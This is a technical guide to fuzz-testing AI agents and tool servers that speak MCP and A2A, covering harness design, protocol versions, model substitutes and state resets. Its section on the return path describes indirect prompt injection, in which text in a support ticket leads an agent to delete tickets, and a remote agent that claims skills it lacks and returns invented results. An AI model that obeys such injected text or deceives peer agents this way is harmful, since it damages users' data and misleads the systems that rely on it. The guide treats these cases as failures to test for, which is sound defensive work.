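# Testing AI agents that receive structured messages over a network

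## Agents that receive messages, and how fuzz testing works

An AI agent is a program in which a language model's output determines what ordinary software does next, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a command. The software returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Many agents now do this by exchanging structured messages over a network or a pipe, usually in JSON, a text format made of named fields.

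Two open standards define most of these messages. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent hand a task to another. The Linux Foundation now hosts both. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes MCP as the vertical link between an agent and the tools it controls, and A2A as the horizontal link between peer agents that cannot see each other's internal workings.

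Operators of such an agent need to know how it behaves when a message is malformed, arrives out of order or comes from an attacker. Testers usually check this in ordinary software by fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs, most of them slightly wrong, and monitors the software for failures. The technique matured on programs that read a file, a simpler case that shows what testers lose when the target is an agent.

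### The fuzzing loop

Take a small program that imports support tickets. It reads one file, prints the number of tickets it found, and exits. A fuzzer tests it like this:

```
queue = a few valid ticket files
seen  = no branches yet
repeat:
    seed  = pick one file from queue
    input = seed with a small random change
    result, branches = run the importer on input
    if the oracle flags result: save input as a failure
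    if branches has anything not in seen:
        add input to queue, add its branches to seen
    else: discard input
```

A seed is an input that the fuzzer keeps as a starting point for changes. The tester supplies the first few. A change can be as crude as flipping a bit, deleting a line or replacing a ticket count of 2 with four billion. The fuzzer then starts a fresh copy of the importer on the changed file, while light instrumentation inside the program records which branches ran (a branch is a point where the code can go one of two ways). Testers call this greybox fuzzing because the fuzzer gets some information from inside the target without analysing its source code. The oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run failed. For a file reader, it can simply count a run as failed if the program crashes, exceeds a time limit or triggers a memory checker.

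The fuzzer keeps an input if it exercises at least one branch that no earlier input exercised.

An example shows how much this rule helps. Suppose the importer accepts only files that begin with the four bytes TKT1, and the tester has no valid file to start from. A fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at once succeeds once in 256⁴ attempts, or about 4.3 billion. Now suppose the importer compares the bytes one after another and stops at the first mismatch. Each correct byte then opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that file and builds on it. If it changes one of the four bytes at random each time, the chance of fixing the next byte is 1 in 1,024, and it needs about 4,096 attempts in all. It needs fewer attempts only because new branches reveal partial progress. Branches don't reveal such progress in a language model, because its arithmetic follows much the same path through the code whatever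 the input.

### What changes when the target keeps running

From here on, an invented tool server for a support desk replaces the importer as the running example. This service offers two tools. `search_tickets(query, limit)` returns tickets that match a text query, where `limit` is a whole number from 1 to 100. `delete_ticket(ticket_id)` permanently deletes one ticket. The server starts once and then handles messages until somebody stops it.

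A single message is often useless as a test. For example, `delete_ticket` has an effect only if it is given the identifier of a real ticket, which the sender normally finds by searching first. The test input therefore becomes an ordered list of messages in which later ones reuse values from earlier replies. The fuzzer can now also drop a message, repeat one, or swap two. Changing an identifier at random wastes time, because it will nearly always produce the same "not found" reply.

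State also carries over from one test to the next. If test 12 deletes ticket T-1042, test 13 searches a different database, and a crash in test 5,000 may be caused by what test 12 did. In that case, replaying only the last message won't reproduce the crash. The tester has to either reset the system between tests, for example from a snapshot (a saved copy of its running state), or keep the complete history since the last reset.

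Replies are also more complicated. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the specification of MCP's network transport, lets a server answer each request with either one JSON object or a stream of events, in which progress notices precede the final response. Several requests can be in flight at once, so the test harness (the tester's program that drives the target) must match each reply to its request. It is also harder to attribute coverage to the right input, because a branch that runs just after message 7 may belong to background work that message 5 started.

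The tester also has to decide when a run is over. The importer exited once all the effects of the input had happened, but a server gives no such signal. Under the MCP transport rules, a stream "SHOULD" close after the final response, which is a strong recommendation but not a requirement, and the server may still have queued work after that. Ten seconds of silence could mean a hang or a slow database. The harness therefore has to end the run itself, usually with a time limit, and any limit will raise some false alarms or miss some slow failures.

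### Model, scaffold and tools

A tool server is ordinary software, and most of the difficulties above apply to any web service. An agent adds a language model, and it helps to consider the model, the scaffold and the tools separately.

The model takes text and produces text. Given a user's request and a list of available tools, it may produce a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with certain arguments. Operators usually run models with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different calls on different runs.

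The scaffold, which some papers call the "agent harness", is the ordinary code around the model. It assembles the model's input, parses its output, sends the tool call, and adds the result to the conversation before the next round. It can also contain safeguards, such as a confirmation prompt before a deletion. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, defines the MCP terms: the *host* is the application that contains the model, the *client* is the connector inside the host, and the *server* is the program that offers the tools. The host and client are both part of the scaffold.

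Tools carry out an agent's actions, so they are where a fault can cause damage. Suppose the support desk's database slows to a halt because a tool call requested 500,000 tickets. The model composed an argument outside the permitted range, the scaffold forwarded it without a check, and the tool server passed it on to the database. Only a trace, the ordered record of messages and tool calls in one run, lets a tester tell these three faults apart. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, says that servers must validate all tool inputs. By that standard, the server would be defective even if no model ever requested 500,000 tickets.

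### One tool call under MCP

MCP names its versions by date, and the current version is 2026-07-28. The maintainers locked a release candidate on 21 May 2026 and made it final on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The main change in this version is that the protocol is now stateless, so each request can be handled without relying on earlier ones.

Under the previous version, 2025-11-25, every conversation opened with a handshake:

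```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "initialize", "id": 1,
 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "desk-agent", "version": "1.0"},
            "capabilities": {},
            "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
```

The `jsonrpc` field marks the message as JSON-RPC, a general convention for calling a named method on another machine, and the `id` matches a reply to its request. The server used to reply with its own capabilities, and with a session identifier if it kept sessions, and the client then confirmed that it was ready. A `server/discover` request, which every server must support but clients may skip, has replaced this exchange.

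The first necessary step today is therefore the tool listing. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the support desk's reply contains an entry like this for each tool:

```json
{"name": "search_tickets",
 "description": "Find support tickets that match a text query",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "query": {"type": "string"},
     "limit": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 100}},
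   "required": ["query", "limit"]}}
```

The `inputSchema` is a machine-readable description of the arguments, and a fuzzer can read it as easily as an agent can. The `description` is for the model, which has little else to go on when it selects a tool. Suppose that a user has asked about refunds. The model composes a call, and the client sends it:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
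Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_tickets

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "search_tickets",
   "arguments": {"query": "refund", "limit": 10},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "desk-agent", "version": "1.0"},
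     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The `_meta` block carries what the handshake used to settle once. The server runs the search and returns a result, which the scaffold hands to the model:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
                "text": "1 ticket: T-1042, customer charged twice"}],
   "isError": false}}
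```

Servers report errors in two forms, and a tester who confuses them will misread results. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which is a JSON-RPC message with an `error` field and a code such as -32602. A call to `search_tickets` with a limit of 500 should produce an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a plain-language explanation. The specification recommends that clients show the second kind to the model so it can correct the argument and try again. An `isError` reply to a bad argument is therefore a sign that the server's validation works.

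### What the stateless revision changes for testers

The differences that matter most in a test harness come from the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog and the transport specification:

| | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Handshake before any other work | None | One request can be a complete test case |
| State across calls | Session identifier in a header | Handles that the server issues and the client returns as ordinary arguments | The harness copies handles from replies into later calls |
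| Server needs input during a call | Server sends the client a request of its own | Server returns an `input_required` result, and the client repeats the call with the answers | The repeated call is a new kind of sequence to test |
| Cancelling over HTTP | Client sends a cancellation notice | Client closes the response stream | A harness that times out and disconnects also cancels the call |
| Broken response stream | Client could resume it | The request is lost, and the client sends it again under a new `id` | `delete_ticket` may run twice |

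The first row has part of the file reader's advantage, because a fuzzer can send one self-contained message without replaying an opening exchange before each test. But the maintainers point out that the application behind a stateless protocol may not be stateless. If one test deletes tickets, they are still missing in the next.

The new version also requires the headers of an HTTP request to repeat certain fields of its body, such as the method and the tool name. A server that processes the body must reject any request in which they differ. A fuzzer that changes the tool name only in the body will collect thousands of identical rejections and never reach the code that runs after this check. It should change the header and body together most of the time, and let them differ only when testing the rejection rule.

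A fuzzer can also change the `requestState` field. When a server needs more input, it can put its progress in this field, and the client sends it back with the answers. *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide for Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript development kit, warns that the returned value is untrusted input and that servers should protect it against tampering.

Old and new protocol versions will coexist for some time, and a harness can easily test the wrong one. The TypeScript kit still speaks the 2025 protocol unless the developer opts in to the new one, so upgrading the kit alone does not change the messages it sends. The Ruby kit's client tries the new version by default and falls back to the handshake if the server does not support it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*. Two harnesses with identical test cases may therefore exercise different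 code in the same server. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) also describes a worse case, in which an old server receives a new-style request and processes it under the old rules without any error. Each test's trace should therefore record the protocol version that the test used.

Tests from the weeks before the final release also need rechecking. The new result type was spelled `inputRequired` in the release candidate's announcement but is `input_required` in the final specification, and the maintainers renumbered several error codes before the final release.

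### One task under A2A

A2A handles longer pieces of work. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Beta1 Released* notes that version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification is final. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this version renamed the method `message/send` to `SendMessage` and the state `completed` to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. The specification allows three encodings, of which JSON-RPC is the closest to MCP.

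Suppose that a billing agent at another company needs help from the support-desk agent. It first fetches the Agent Card, a JSON document in which the support-desk agent declares its identity, skills, address and login requirements. It authenticates, and then submits the work:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {"message": {
   "messageId": "m-1", "role": "ROLE_USER",
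   "parts": [{"text": "List open tickets about double charges."}]}}}
```

The support-desk agent may reply directly, or it may open a task, which has an identifier and a state:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {"task": {
   "id": "task-77", "contextId": "ctx-9",
   "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED"}}}}
```

The billing agent can now ask for the task's state at intervals with `GetTask`, or subscribe to a stream of updates. The state moves to `TASK_STATE_WORKING` while the support-desk agent calls its own tools, and at the end the task looks like this:

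```json
{"id": "task-77", "contextId": "ctx-9",
 "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
 "artifacts": [{"artifactId": "a-1",
   "parts": [{"text": "T-1042, customer charged twice"}]}]}
```

An artifact is what a task produces. A harness should not depend on receiving every intermediate state, because a reply can contain a task that is already complete, as in the example in the documentation of Corti, a health-care AI company.

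The four terminal states are completed, failed, canceled and rejected. They give a tester a defined end to look for, which a bare tool server lacks. The remote agent may never reach one of these states, because it can pause to request more input or a new login, and Lotfi and colleagues point out that this loop can repeat without limit. Testers therefore still need to set a time limit.

The meaning of a missing version header also varies. The Agentic AI Foundation says that a client must send the header `A2A-Version: 1.0` with every request, and that a missing header means version 0.3. Corti's interface treats a missing header as 1.0. A harness that always sends the header avoids the ambiguity, but a test that omits it would show which rule an agent follows.

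### Three places to put a test message

A tester can insert messages at three points in such a system, and the choice decides which parts run and what a failure means.

The simplest method is to send messages straight to the tool server, with no agent in between. The tester writes the tool call and can put anything in any field, such as a limit of 0 or 101, a limit written as a word, or a ticket identifier ten thousand characters long. Runs are fast and need no model. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, actively tested 414 of them this way, and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some were SQL injection, in which text from an argument runs as a database command. Only 19 of the 68 advisories were public when Padilla wrote, so outsiders could not check the rest. These tests can show that a tool is defective, but not whether an agent would ever send the message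 that triggers the defect.

When the tester sends requests to the agent and lets the model compose the tool calls, the tester controls only the words of the request. An out-of-range value, such as a limit of 101, may never reach the server, whatever the wording, because the model follows the schema or the scaffold corrects the value. But some failures appear only in these tests. For example, a user asks the agent to find duplicate tickets, and the agent deletes them. Each message was valid and the tool server worked correctly, so the fault lies in the agent's choice of action. These tests are slower, cost money for every model call, and vary from one run to the next. If the agent is reachable only over A2A, the tester also cannot see which tools it called, because the protocol is designed to hide a remote agent's inner workings from its clients. The agent's developers can record a full trace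 from inside, so their tests can establish far more.

The remaining point is the return path, where the tester acts as a tool server or a remote agent and controls the replies. Some of these tests check only the scaffold, for example by sending a reply that breaks the tool's declared output format. MCP requires servers to follow a declared output format but only recommends that clients check it, so a scaffold that accepts every reply unchecked still complies with the specification. Other tests check the model. Anyone who can file a support ticket can write text that `search_tickets` will later return to the agent, and that text may contain instructions. This is indirect prompt injection. In the running example, the agent fails if its user asked only for a search and it calls `delete_ticket` because of instructions in a ticket.

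A hostile reply may have no flaw that software can easily detect. Lotfi and colleagues found that a remote agent can advertise skills it does not have, receive confidential data because of those claims, and return invented results without causing a protocol error. A harness on the return path that checks only for malformed messages and error codes would record that exchange as a success.

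## Connecting a test program to a message-driven agent

Like an ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) client, a test harness for the support-desk server opens a connection, sends requests and reads the replies. But it also has to send messages that no correct client would send, and an official client library makes that difficult. The client in MCP's TypeScript SDK raises an error instead of sending a method that the agreed protocol version lacks. It also answers `input_required` results automatically, for up to ten rounds by default, and hides the `resultType` field from the calling code. A harness that tests how a server handles protocol errors therefore needs to write its own messages.

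### Opening the connection

MCP has two standard transports. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the one for local servers. The harness starts the server as a child process, writes one JSON message per line to its standard input, and reads one message per line from its standard output. Because a newline ends a message, a mutation that inserts a raw newline into a call produces two broken messages. To put a newline inside the `query` argument, the tester must escape it as `\n`.

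The server may write logs to standard error, so output there doesn't by itself indicate a fault. Standard output is reserved for MCP messages, and a leftover debugging print there is a defect. The harness should record the stray line and keep running rather than crash when it can't parse the line as JSON.

With HTTP, the server is already running, and the harness sends each message as a separate POST request to a single address. Some server code runs only over HTTP. For example, the Model Context Protocol requires HTTP servers to reject requests with an invalid `Origin` header, to stop hostile websites from reaching local servers. The stdio transport has no headers, so tests that use only stdio don't exercise this check or the check that headers match the message body.

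The server may not support the current protocol version. For stdio, the specification recommends sending `server/discover` first. A current server returns its supported versions or an error that only current servers use. If the harness receives any other error or no response, it should fall back to the old `initialize` handshake. If the server then assigns a session identifier, the harness must include it in every later request.

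Probing a server for its protocol version can produce false crash reports. Some stdio servers, including those built on the official Rust kit, exit if they receive anything before `initialize`, so the TypeScript kit probes a disposable copy of the process. Over HTTP, it treats a probe timeout as an error to avoid mistaking a dead server for an old one. Its guide also advises against automatic probing in debugging tools that need identical logs on every run. A test harness needs identical logs too, so it should determine the version once and use that version for all later tests.

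### Matching replies and setting time limits

Suppose the harness sends a slow search as request 7 and a quick one as request 8. Over stdio, the server's output might look like this:

```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"notifications/progress","params":{"progressToken":"p-7","progress":40}}
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":8,"result":{"resultType":"complete","content":[],"isError":false}}
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"result":{"resultType":"complete","content":[],"isError":false}}
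```

The first line has no `id` because it is a notification, a message that expects no reply. The harness matches this notification to request 7 using a progress token that the harness attached to that request. A harness that paired each line with the next unanswered request would mistake the notification for the result of request 7, and every later pairing would be wrong. The harness should keep a table of open requests and never reuse an identifier within a run. Over HTTP, each reply arrives in the response to its own POST, so replies to different requests can't get mixed up in this way.

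Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a timeout for every request. A client may reset the timeout when a progress notice arrives, but it should also enforce a maximum that progress notices can't extend. The harness therefore needs two limits, such as 5 seconds without any message and 60 seconds in total. The total limit ends the request even if the server keeps reporting progress forever.

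When a limit expires, the harness should cancel the request by closing the response stream over HTTP or by sending `notifications/cancelled` over stdio. Otherwise the slow search may still be running when the next test starts. A reply can still arrive after the cancellation, because the two messages may cross in transit. The harness should log that reply under the cancelled request's identifier and keep it out of the current test's result.

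Proxies can also trigger false timeouts. Some buffer events before forwarding them, so a healthy server appears silent. Servers should send the header `X-Accel-Buffering: no` to turn off this buffering.

### Knowing when the target is ready

Older network fuzzers relied on fixed pauses. AFLNet, an influential example, acts as a client and sends mutated messages to a server over a real connection. *SnapFuzz* (Andronidis and Cadar, 2022) identifies three pauses that AFLNet users have to configure: one while the server starts, one while the fuzzer waits for a reply before giving up, and one after each packet. *Nyx-Net* (2021) reports that AFLNet often ran fewer than ten tests a second.

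SnapFuzz removes the pauses by intercepting the target's system calls (its requests to the operating system). When the target is about to read or write, SnapFuzz notifies the fuzzer, which can act at once. Andronidis and Cadar measured speeds 8.4 to 62.8 times those of AFLNet on five servers. Part of that speedup comes from other changes, such as keeping files in memory, so the figures overstate the effect of better timing.

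A well-formed MCP request needs none of this, because its final response shows that the server has dealt with it. A malformed message may get no reply at all. The previous protocol version had a `ping` request to check that a server was alive, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists it among the removals. A harness can send `server/discover` instead. A reply shows that the server is alive and still reading messages, but it may still be working on the earlier message.

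The orderly way to stop a stdio server is to close its input, wait for it to exit, and kill it only if it doesn't. SnapFuzz kills the target immediately to save time, and Andronidis and Cadar acknowledge that this can miss bugs in the shutdown code. One compromise would be to shut the server down properly after, say, every thousandth test.

### Recording the trace

The trace should record the exact bytes of every message, its direction and time, and the server's standard error and exit code. Storing only the parsed JSON can lose details needed to reproduce a bug. For example, if a mutated call contains the field `limit` twice, many parsers keep only the last value, so replaying the parsed version would not trigger a bug caused by the duplicate.

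Two optional fields make the trace more useful. In the current version, a server sends log notifications only for requests that specify a log level. The specification also reserves a `traceparent` field, which carries an identifier from one program to the next. If the harness gives each test its own value, and the server and database pass it on, the tester can tell which message started a slow database query.

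### In-process calls and real network traffic

A harness can also skip the transport and call the server's message handler directly, within the same process. According to Model Context Protocol's *Testing*, the client in the official Python kit accepts a server object in place of an address and needs no child process or network port. If the server fails outside a tool's own code, a remote client receives only "Internal server error", but the in-process client can be set to raise the original exception. With the TypeScript kit, a test can also run the header checks without opening a connection, by passing the handler a complete HTTP request.

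In-process tests are fast and make failures easy to locate, but they miss faults in the layers they skip. The support-desk server could pass all of them and still fail in use because of a stray print on standard output, a mishandled disconnection, or a wrong setting in its start-up command. They can also report false failures when the harness gives the handler a value that the transport would have rejected.

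Tests over a real connection do cover those layers. Agent-Hellboy's *MCP Server Fuzzer*, for example, connects over HTTP or stdio, discovers the server's tools, and sends realistic values before hostile ones. But each test takes longer, and two different crashes may produce the same generic error message. Running the same test with and without a real connection helps locate a fault, because a failure that occurs only over HTTP suggests a problem in the transport. mcpkit's *testutil* (2026), a Go package, had a helper that ran one test over four transports, though the library's latest version no longer includes the package.

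pmcp, a Rust software kit for MCP, shows how a project can make such tests routine. It has four fuzz targets, which are small programs that each pass fuzzer input to one part of the kit: `protocol_parsing`, `jsonrpc_handling`, `transport_layer` and `auth_flows`. The names follow the layers that a message crosses. In the support-desk server, typical faults at these layers would be a crash on truncated JSON, a reply with the wrong `id`, a message lost because it arrived in two pieces, and an expired login that still works.

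Each pmcp target runs for up to 300 seconds every night and whenever someone proposes a change to the source code. The workflow keeps the fuzzer's collected inputs between runs, so each run builds on earlier ones. Developers can also manually start a longer job, with six hours per target. That job ignores the fuzzer's exit status, so a crash doesn't mark it as failed and someone has to check the saved files. These tests don't involve a language model or cover the tools that developers build with the kit.

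*InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) extends in-process fuzzing to longer conversations. The tester adds a one-line hook where the program passes messages between its parts. The hook first records normal traffic. To test a message late in a conversation, it replays the earlier recorded messages unchanged and then delivers the mutated one.

On two of three targets, InterceptFuzz reached significantly more branches than an adapted AFLNet and a simpler fuzzer. The targets were simulated radio networks, so the results may not apply to tool servers. The method also requires the program to behave identically on every replay, which a tool server can be made to do but an agent with a live model generally can't.

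### Redirecting sockets to standard input

Many fuzzers, including AFL, deliver their input through a file or standard input, while a network server reads from a socket, the operating system's endpoint for a connection. Desocketing lets a tester use these fuzzers without rewriting the server. The tester loads a small library into the server process, where it replaces the standard network functions. The library simulates a client connection, and when the server reads from that connection, it receives the fuzzer's input.

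An early library of this kind, preeny, starts two extra threads for every socket to copy data back and forth. AFL++'s *socketfuzz* packages part of preeny for cases where the tester can't change the source code. lolcads' *Fuzzing Network Applications with AFL and libdesock* (2022) describes preeny's threads as slow and unstable, and presents a replacement that imitates the network functions without extra threads. The replacement was five times faster than preeny but didn't increase the number of tests per second, which depended mainly on the server and the input.

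The library alone is often not enough. To fuzz vsftpd, a file-transfer server, lolcads also had to stop it from starting a new process for each connection and remove a memory limit, a signal handler, and an error routine that looped forever because the connection wasn't a real socket. The fuzzer was therefore testing a somewhat different program from the one people deploy, and it couldn't find bugs in the parts lolcads had disabled.

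Desocketing also loses the boundaries between messages. Cisco Talos describes a server that read the whole test file at once and reached its end after processing only the first request. Adding delimiters to the file to separate the requests fixed this. Siroš and colleagues object that ordinary mutations often damage the delimiters or the early messages. In their experiments, however, a fuzzer that used delimiters covered more branches than AFLNet in every campaign on two targets. On one of those targets, it also found the same crashes as InterceptFuzz, although it found some of them less often.

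Parallel activity is harder to preserve. GitHub Security Lab warns that preeny's approach can be too coarse for file-transfer servers, where uploads and downloads overlap. Some newer tools run a server's threads one at a time to make every run repeatable, but this may hide a bug that needs two simultaneous deletions.

MCP servers rarely need desocketing. A stdio server already reads newline-delimited messages from standard input, and the official SDKs let a harness call an HTTP server's handler directly. Desocketing is mainly useful for a compiled HTTP server whose source code the tester doesn't have.

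### Live, scripted, replayed and cheaper models

When the target is the whole agent, the tester must also decide what will answer the scaffold's requests to the model. Scaffolds usually send these requests over a network, so changing one address in the configuration is often enough to redirect them.

A scripted model is a small program that returns text the tester wrote in advance, in place of the real model's output. The tester can make it produce a tool call with broken JSON, call a nonexistent tool, or repeat the same call a thousand times. The tester can also make it request `delete_ticket` immediately to check whether the scaffold asks the user for confirmation. These tests are fast and repeatable, so they suit greybox fuzzing of the scaffold. They show how the scaffold handles a bad decision, but don't measure how often the real model would make one.

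A scripted model can also test cases that ordinary requests don't reach, because it can directly request any tool an agent is allowed to use. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) generated natural-language requests meant to make agents use every tool they were allowed to use, but these triggered only 54 of 75 combinations of agent and tool.

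A replayed model returns answers recorded from an earlier live run. Because the sequences are realistic, replay is good for reproducing a failure and for checking whether a change to the scaffold or a tool has broken something. It becomes misleading when the new run departs from the recording. Suppose the recorded model found ticket T-1042 and then deleted it. If the search now returns T-2001, the agent will still delete T-1042, and the tester may blame the agent for a mistake that the replay caused. The harness should compare each request to the model with the recorded one and stop at the first meaningful difference.

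A cheaper model reacts to what it reads, so it can expose confusing tool descriptions and produce combinations of calls that testers didn't think to script. Its failure rate is little guide to the deployed model's. It may follow instructions in a malicious ticket that the deployed model would ignore, or lack the skill to carry out a harmful sequence that the deployed model would complete. Any test it fails needs to be rerun with the deployed model, and a pass doesn't mean the deployed model would also pass.

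Only a test with the live model can show which actions the deployed agent chooses, but it is the slowest and most expensive option. If the test fails, the tester may have to rerun it with a scripted or replayed model to find out whether the scaffold contributed to the failure.

### Proxies and fake tool servers

To control what the agent receives from its tools, the tester can connect it to a fake tool server. The fake server returns a tool list in response to `tools/list` and a reply the tester chooses in response to `tools/call`. When the agent calls `delete_ticket`, the fake server records the call without deleting anything. The tester can also make the server close the connection just before replying, to see whether the agent repeats the call.

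Some tests of the scaffold require a fake server. For example, an HTTP server can mark tool arguments for copying into request headers, and a client must discard any tool with an invalid marking while keeping the others. A fake server can offer one tool with a valid marking and one with an invalid marking, and check which the agent can still use. The test has to run over HTTP because clients may ignore these markings over stdio.

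Caching can spoil such tests without a visible error. Tool lists now carry a `ttlMs` value, which is how many milliseconds a client may reuse them. If the fake changes a tool description between tests, the agent may keep using the old one. When `ttlMs` is 0, the client should not rely on a saved copy.

A proxy sits between the agent and the real tool server, forwarding most messages unchanged and altering or dropping selected ones. For HTTP, the tester gives the agent the proxy's address. For stdio, the agent launches a wrapper program, which launches the real server and copies lines in both directions. The real server generates most of each reply, so the proxy might change only the number of tickets found. The real server also carries out any deletions the agent requests, unless the proxy blocks them.

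Research on network fuzzing gives some support for this approach. *No Peer, no Cry* (2024) used fault injection to produce messages that were unexpected but still close enough to the protocol to reach deeper code. Its fuzzer covered more code and found more bugs than the other network fuzzers in the evaluation, and it could test clients as well as servers. The paper didn't cover agents, whose clients also pass the messages they receive to a language model.

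### The test budget

The choice of setup largely determines how many tests a project can afford. These figures are invented, and assume that tests run one after another:

| Setup | Time per test | Tests per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent directly to the tool server | 5 ms | 720,000 |
| Whole agent with a scripted model | 200 ms | 18,000 |
| Whole agent with a live model | 20 s | 180 |

An hour of sending messages directly therefore runs as many tests as 4,000 hours with a live model. Delays in the harness can remove most of this advantage. A fixed pause of 50 ms after each message would cut the 720,000 tests to about 65,000. Without the pause, if 1 message in 100 gets no reply and the harness waits 10 seconds each time, the average test takes about 105 ms and the total falls to about 34,000.

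Live runs can go in parallel, but the total cost rises with the number of runs. At an assumed 4 cents per run, one agent's 180 runs an hour cost $7.20. For $360, fifty agents in parallel would complete 9,000 runs an hour, still only one-eightieth of the number of direct messages.

Rare failures take many runs to detect. Suppose the agent mistakenly deletes a ticket in 2% of runs for one request, and the runs are independent. A tester who does ten runs has about an 82% chance of missing the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester needs 149 runs, which take about 50 minutes with a live model for this one test case.

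## Isolating the agent and resetting its state

Testers isolate an agent so that earlier tests don't affect later ones and so that its side effects don't reach real systems. A single measure rarely does both. For example, if a support-desk agent deletes a ticket and emails a customer during a test, restoring a saved copy of its machine brings back the ticket but can't recall the email. Disconnecting the machine from the network before the test would stop the email, but the ticket would still be missing when the next test starts.

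### What a leftover change does to the next test

Suppose again that test 12 deletes ticket T-1042, and nobody restores it. Test 13 then checks whether `delete_ticket` refuses a caller whose login has expired, by trying to delete T-1042 with an expired login. The server has a bug and never checks the login, but it returns a "not found" error because the ticket no longer exists. The oracle accepts any error, so the test passes. On a fresh database, the same message would have deleted the ticket and exposed the bug.

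Leftover changes also cause false alarms. If test 14 searches for "refund", expects one ticket and gets none, the tester may look for a fault in the search code. In greybox fuzzing, leftover changes also affect which inputs enter the queue. If test 13 is the first to reach the "not found" branch, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed, although the same input would take a different path on a fresh database.

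The database is only one of the places where state survives a message:

| Where the state is | Support-desk example | Restart | Container rebuild | Virtual-machine snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Conversation history, open sessions, cached searches | Resets | Resets | Resets |
| Agent's long-term memory | A saved note that T-1042 is a duplicate | Remains | Resets if stored inside the container | Resets if stored inside the machine |
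| Files | An exported list of tickets | Remains | Resets if stored inside the container | Resets if stored inside the machine |
| Database | The missing ticket T-1042 | Remains | Resets if stored inside the container | Resets if stored inside the machine |
| Remote accounts | A sent email, a used-up request quota | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Long-term memory is easy to overlook because it belongs to the agent rather than the tool server. If an earlier test left a note in memory that T-1042 is safe to delete, the agent may delete T-1042 in a later test where it was asked only to search. The tester would then look for the cause in the wording of the search request.

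### Choosing a reset method

Restarting a process is the simplest reset, but it clears only what that process held in memory. The tester has to restart both the scaffold and the tool server, or the agent may continue an old conversation with a new server.

A clean-up script undoes specific changes. For the support desk, it might reload the database from a saved copy, delete exported files and empty the agent's memory. It resets only what its author thought of. If a new version of the server also writes a search index to disk, the old script doesn't delete the index, so deleted tickets may still appear in searches. But a script can reset some remote state that the other methods can't, for example by emptying a test mailbox.

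A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, which starts from a fixed image. Rebuilding it discards everything the processes wrote inside the container. Developers often keep the database on a volume outside the container so that it survives a rebuild. That is sensible in production, but it means that rebuilding the container during testing does not restore the missing ticket T-1042.

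A virtual-machine snapshot saves the memory, disk and device state of a whole simulated computer. Restoring the snapshot returns all processes together to the point they had reached when it was taken, even if they were in the middle of a task.

Whether to do a full reset after every test depends on how long a test takes. Suppose a container takes 2 seconds to rebuild. If each test sends a message directly to the tool server and takes 5 ms, rebuilding after every test would reduce throughput from 720,000 tests an hour to about 1,800. If each test runs a live model and takes 20 seconds, rebuilding would reduce throughput only from 180 tests an hour to about 164. A full reset after every test is therefore practical with a live model.

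For direct messages, the tester can reset after every 500 tests instead, which still allows about 400,000 tests an hour. When a failure appears, the tester replays everything since the last reset. Alternatively, each test can create its own ticket and change only that one, although leftover tickets will gradually fill the search results.

A reset can fail without raising an error. To catch this, the harness can run a fixed search after each reset and compare the reply with a stored one. Running the same tests in a different order also helps. If a test of the tool server passes in one order and fails in another, some state has probably survived the reset.

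### How network fuzzers made resets fast

AFL, the file fuzzer that AFLNet builds on, already had a fast way to reset memory. It loads the target program once, freezes it just before its main function starts, and copies the frozen process for each new input. Each copy starts with clean memory, and AFL doesn't have to reload the program.

Copying a process doesn't undo changes to files, and network servers write many files. AFLNet therefore requires its users to write clean-up scripts. SnapFuzz, which Andronidis and Cadar built on AFLNet, removes the need for scripts that clean up files. It keeps the target's files in memory and discards the changes after each test.

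SnapFuzz also freezes the target later, just before it reads its first input or starts a new thread. Dnsmasq, a small name server, makes about 1,200 system calls before it is ready for input, so freezing later saves a lot of repeated work. The freeze has to happen before any new thread starts because copying a process on Linux preserves only one thread.

One million tests of LightFTP, a file-transfer server, took 35 hours and 35 minutes under AFLNet and 34 minutes under SnapFuzz. The two tools produced identical coverage statistics and bug counts for the same number of tests, so SnapFuzz's advantage was speed. That speed helped it find 12 more crashes than AFLNet across the five servers.

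*Nyx-Net* applies the same idea to a whole virtual machine. Its fuzzer takes a snapshot just before the target reads the first byte of input. After each test, it restores only the parts of memory that changed, so a reset is fast even if the server took a long time to start. On small targets, it can reset about 12,000 times a second. Because the snapshot covers the whole machine, a reset also restores a database that runs in a separate process.

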